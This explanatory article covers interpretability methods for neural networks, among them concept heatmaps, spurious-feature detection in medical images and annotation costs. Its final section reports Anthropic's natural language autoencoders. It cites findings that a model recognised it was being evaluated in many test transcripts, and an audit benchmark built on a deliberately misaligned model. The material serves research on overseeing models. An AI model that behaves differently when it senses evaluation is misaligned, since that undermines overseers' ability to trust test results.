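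Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate this on a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. A viewer can't tell whether the network used colour, shape or both, or how much the plumage mattered. The paper's heatmaps for other bird species almost always highlight the head or upper body too.

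The restricted heatmaps separate these contributions. Channels 10 and 187 are both relevant at the head. The reference samples for channel 10 all show red spots, and those for channel 187 show black or brown eyes. Two channels for dots are relevant on the torso, and one for elongated dots and stripes is relevant on the wings. The dotted texture contributes most to the classification, although the ordinary heatmap draws attention to the head.

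Suppose, for example, that the red spot contributes 3 units of relevance spread over 10 pixels and the dots contribute 5 units spread over 100 pixels. The spot then has 0.3 units per pixel and the dots have 0.05, so the spot looks six times as bright even though it contributes less overall.

The location can also help check the label. If somebody calls channel 10 "red spot" and its heatmap highlights something that isn't red, the label is wrong for this image. In the flicker image, the heatmap highlighted a red streak in the tail feathers that a viewer might have missed. But the names are still the researchers' interpretations of the reference samples, and a red object in the highlighted area doesn't prove that redness activated the channel.

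CRP can also trace a concept back to simpler ones. Achtibat and colleagues examined a VGG-16 channel that seemed to respond to animals on branches. For a photograph of a bee-eater, they traced the channel's relevance to channels in lower layers. Some of these responded to horizontal wood and knobbly brown surfaces, and others to colourful feathers and threads. The breakdown is specific to the photograph, since a furry animal on a branch could activate the same channel through different lower channels.

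### What the 2022 user study can show

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether the combination helps people answer yes-or-no questions about a network's predictions. Groups of 25 people saw either the new explanations or one of four kinds of ordinary heatmap. People who saw the new explanations were right in 89.1% of the cases where the correct answer was yes and 72.6% of the cases where it was no. They did better than the groups with ordinary heatmaps.

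The study doesn't show which part of the explanation helped. The new explanations contained reference samples as well as heatmaps, so people had more information. No group saw samples chosen by activation (ActMax), which might have worked just as well, so the result can't be credited to ranking by relevance.

False alarms matter for concept labels as they do for neurons. People said yes in 27.4% of the cases where the correct answer was no. If the correct answer were yes in only one case out of ten, almost three quarters of their yes answers would be wrong.

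### Finding spurious features image by image

Data cleaning is the most practical use for sample-level annotations. A spurious feature is something that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, like the plasters in photographs of harmless moles. To remove its influence, researchers usually have to know which images contain it.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, used reference samples for this. If the images for which a neuron is most relevant show plasters, they serve as a first list of images with plasters. The alternative was to group images by their relevance patterns and look for unusual clusters. Only the reference samples revealed that a network estimating children's ages from hand X-rays was using the letter "L", which radiologists place beside a left hand. The dataset scales all hands to a similar size,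 so the letter looks larger beside a younger child's hand.

A list of top samples is a start, but it leaves out most of the images with the feature. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, therefore rank the whole dataset and have people check it from the top. They also replace the single neuron with a concept direction, a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. To find the weights $h$, they train a simple classifier to separate the activations of images with the feature from those of images without it. Each image $x$ with activations $a(x)$ then gets the score

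$$s(x) = h^{\top} a(x).$$

This is the same kind of score that Szegedy and colleagues used for random directions, except that the weights are now learned from examples.

The annotators start with a few known examples, calculate a direction and inspect the highest-scoring unlabelled images. They correct the labels, calculate a new direction and repeat until the labels stop changing.

Pahde and colleagues measure the rankings by average precision. Going down the list, one notes at each image with the feature what share of the images so far have it, and averages these shares. If three images have the feature and they rank first, second and fifth, the average precision is $(1 + 1 + 3/5)/3 \approx 0.87$. These are the results for the tenth convolutional layer of VGG-16, on test images:

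| Spurious feature | Best single neuron | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Ruler | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Pacemaker | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Dark circle, as in a microscope (added by the researchers) | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Time stamp (added) | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Increased brightness (added) | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The plaster neuron gave an image with a plaster a higher score than one without in 94% of pairs, but its average precision was only 0.29. Plasters are another rare concept, so even a small share of errors put many images without plasters near the top of the ranking.

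Directions usually did better than single neurons, though not in every layer. In the last block of a ResNet-50, the best pacemaker neuron scored 0.95 and the direction 0.77. One block earlier, the best neuron scored only 0.20 and the direction 0.83. A researcher who relies on a single neuron could therefore get a very good or very poor result depending on the layer.

These numbers also depend on labels that a real project would not have at the start. Pahde and colleagues used existing labels to train the directions and select the best neurons. The first ranking would probably be worse with directions trained on a handful of examples, or with a neuron chosen by looking at its reference samples. But the existing labels were incomplete, and the rankings found cases that earlier annotators had missed. Some high-scoring images without a label contained a ruler, a pacemaker or faint ink from a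 skin marker.

Scores based on activation are meant to find images that contain the feature. Pahde and colleagues also describe a version that replaces activations with relevances for a particular class, which comes closer to measuring whether the network used the feature. This can help when a feature is valid evidence for one diagnosis but misleading for another.

### How much work remains for people

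Experts still have to look at the top-ranked images and decide which features are spurious, because an unusual cluster may be a rare but medically valid sign. Pahde and colleagues don't report how many images the experts inspected or how long it took, so it is unclear how much work the method saves.

The cost of annotating everything by hand is easier to estimate. For *Error-margin Analysis*, Dalal and colleagues needed to know which of about 30 concepts appeared in each of 1,050 photographs, and the existing object labels were too incomplete. Five crowd workers judged each batch of 30 images, and each received $5 for about 40 minutes of work. That comes to $875 and about 117 hours, or 83 cents per image. At the same rate, labelling the 25,331 skin photographs in one of Pahde and colleagues' datasets would cost about $21,000 and take 2,800 hours. Doctors would charge much more than the crowd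 workers' $7.50 an hour.

Some methods need even more detail. The compositional explanations that La Rosa and Gilpin study require the outline of every concept in every image, drawn by people or another model. Pahde and colleagues produce such outlines automatically, by making a heatmap for the concept direction and keeping only the brighter pixels.

They tested the automatic outlines by using them to retrain a VGG-16 that had learned to associate the dark circle with melanoma. When every test image had a circle, the original network was right 25% of the time. Retraining with automatic outlines raised this to 73%, the same as with exact ones. Yet the automatic outlines overlapped very little with the exact ones, because the heatmaps marked only the edge of the circle. Marking the part the network used was apparently enough to correct it. The method worked less well on a ResNet-50, whose accuracy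 rose from 28% to 43% with automatic outlines and to 51% with exact ones.

### Turning the activity on one input into text

Fixed labels have the same weakness in language models. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that researchers took to represent God. The feature might also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Labeling every passage that activates it "God" would then produce many wrong annotations.

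A newer approach does without fixed labels and describes the activations on one particular input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method of this kind for the company's model Claude. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, explains that it trains two copies of the model together. The first, $f$, receives a list of activations $a$ and writes a description. The second, $g$, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations:

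$$a \;\longrightarrow\; f(a) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat a = g(f(a)).$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat a$ as close as possible to $a$. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, because a description counts as good if the second copy can recover the activations from it.

This has advantages over a list of neuron labels. The description covers a whole pattern of activations, so it can express a combination that no single neuron stands for. It can also change with the context, while a neuron with several meanings keeps the same labels whichever meaning applies. It can also mention things that aren't written in the input. According to Dubach, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised it was being evaluated in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of programming tests, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

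The contrast suggests that the descriptions reflect something real about the two situations, but it doesn't establish that each description is correct. Programming tests look different from ordinary conversations, so the first copy might mention testing whenever the activations indicate a typical test problem, whether or not the model represents the situation as a test.

Good reconstruction can't settle this, because a description may contain false details alongside the right information. If the second copy reconstructs the right activations from "a programming test from a university course", it may have needed only "programming test", and the university may be invented. The style of the descriptions also comes partly from training. Dubach notes that their initial training data came from asking another Claude model to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like, and that a penalty during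 training kept the descriptions close to that style.

A fixed label is easier to check than a description of one set of activations. The label predicts how a neuron will behave on thousands of other inputs, so researchers can count its errors, as with the snowy mountains. The description makes no such prediction, and there are no reference samples to compare it with. It also doesn't show whether the model used the information it describes. To test that, researchers could edit the description, have the second copy turn it back into activations, and insert these into the model to see whether its output changes.

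The descriptions have already helped in audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports a benchmark in which AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than those with other tools, and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data. According to Dubach, they succeeded only 12–15% of the time, which was four to five times the rate for the alternatives.

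Anthropic presents such tools as part of a change in its interpretability research. Its early work focused on mapping models' internal mechanisms, and the company now increasingly applies its methods to real models to understand why they behave as they do. It says that understanding a model's inner workings in plain language makes unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning easier to detect.
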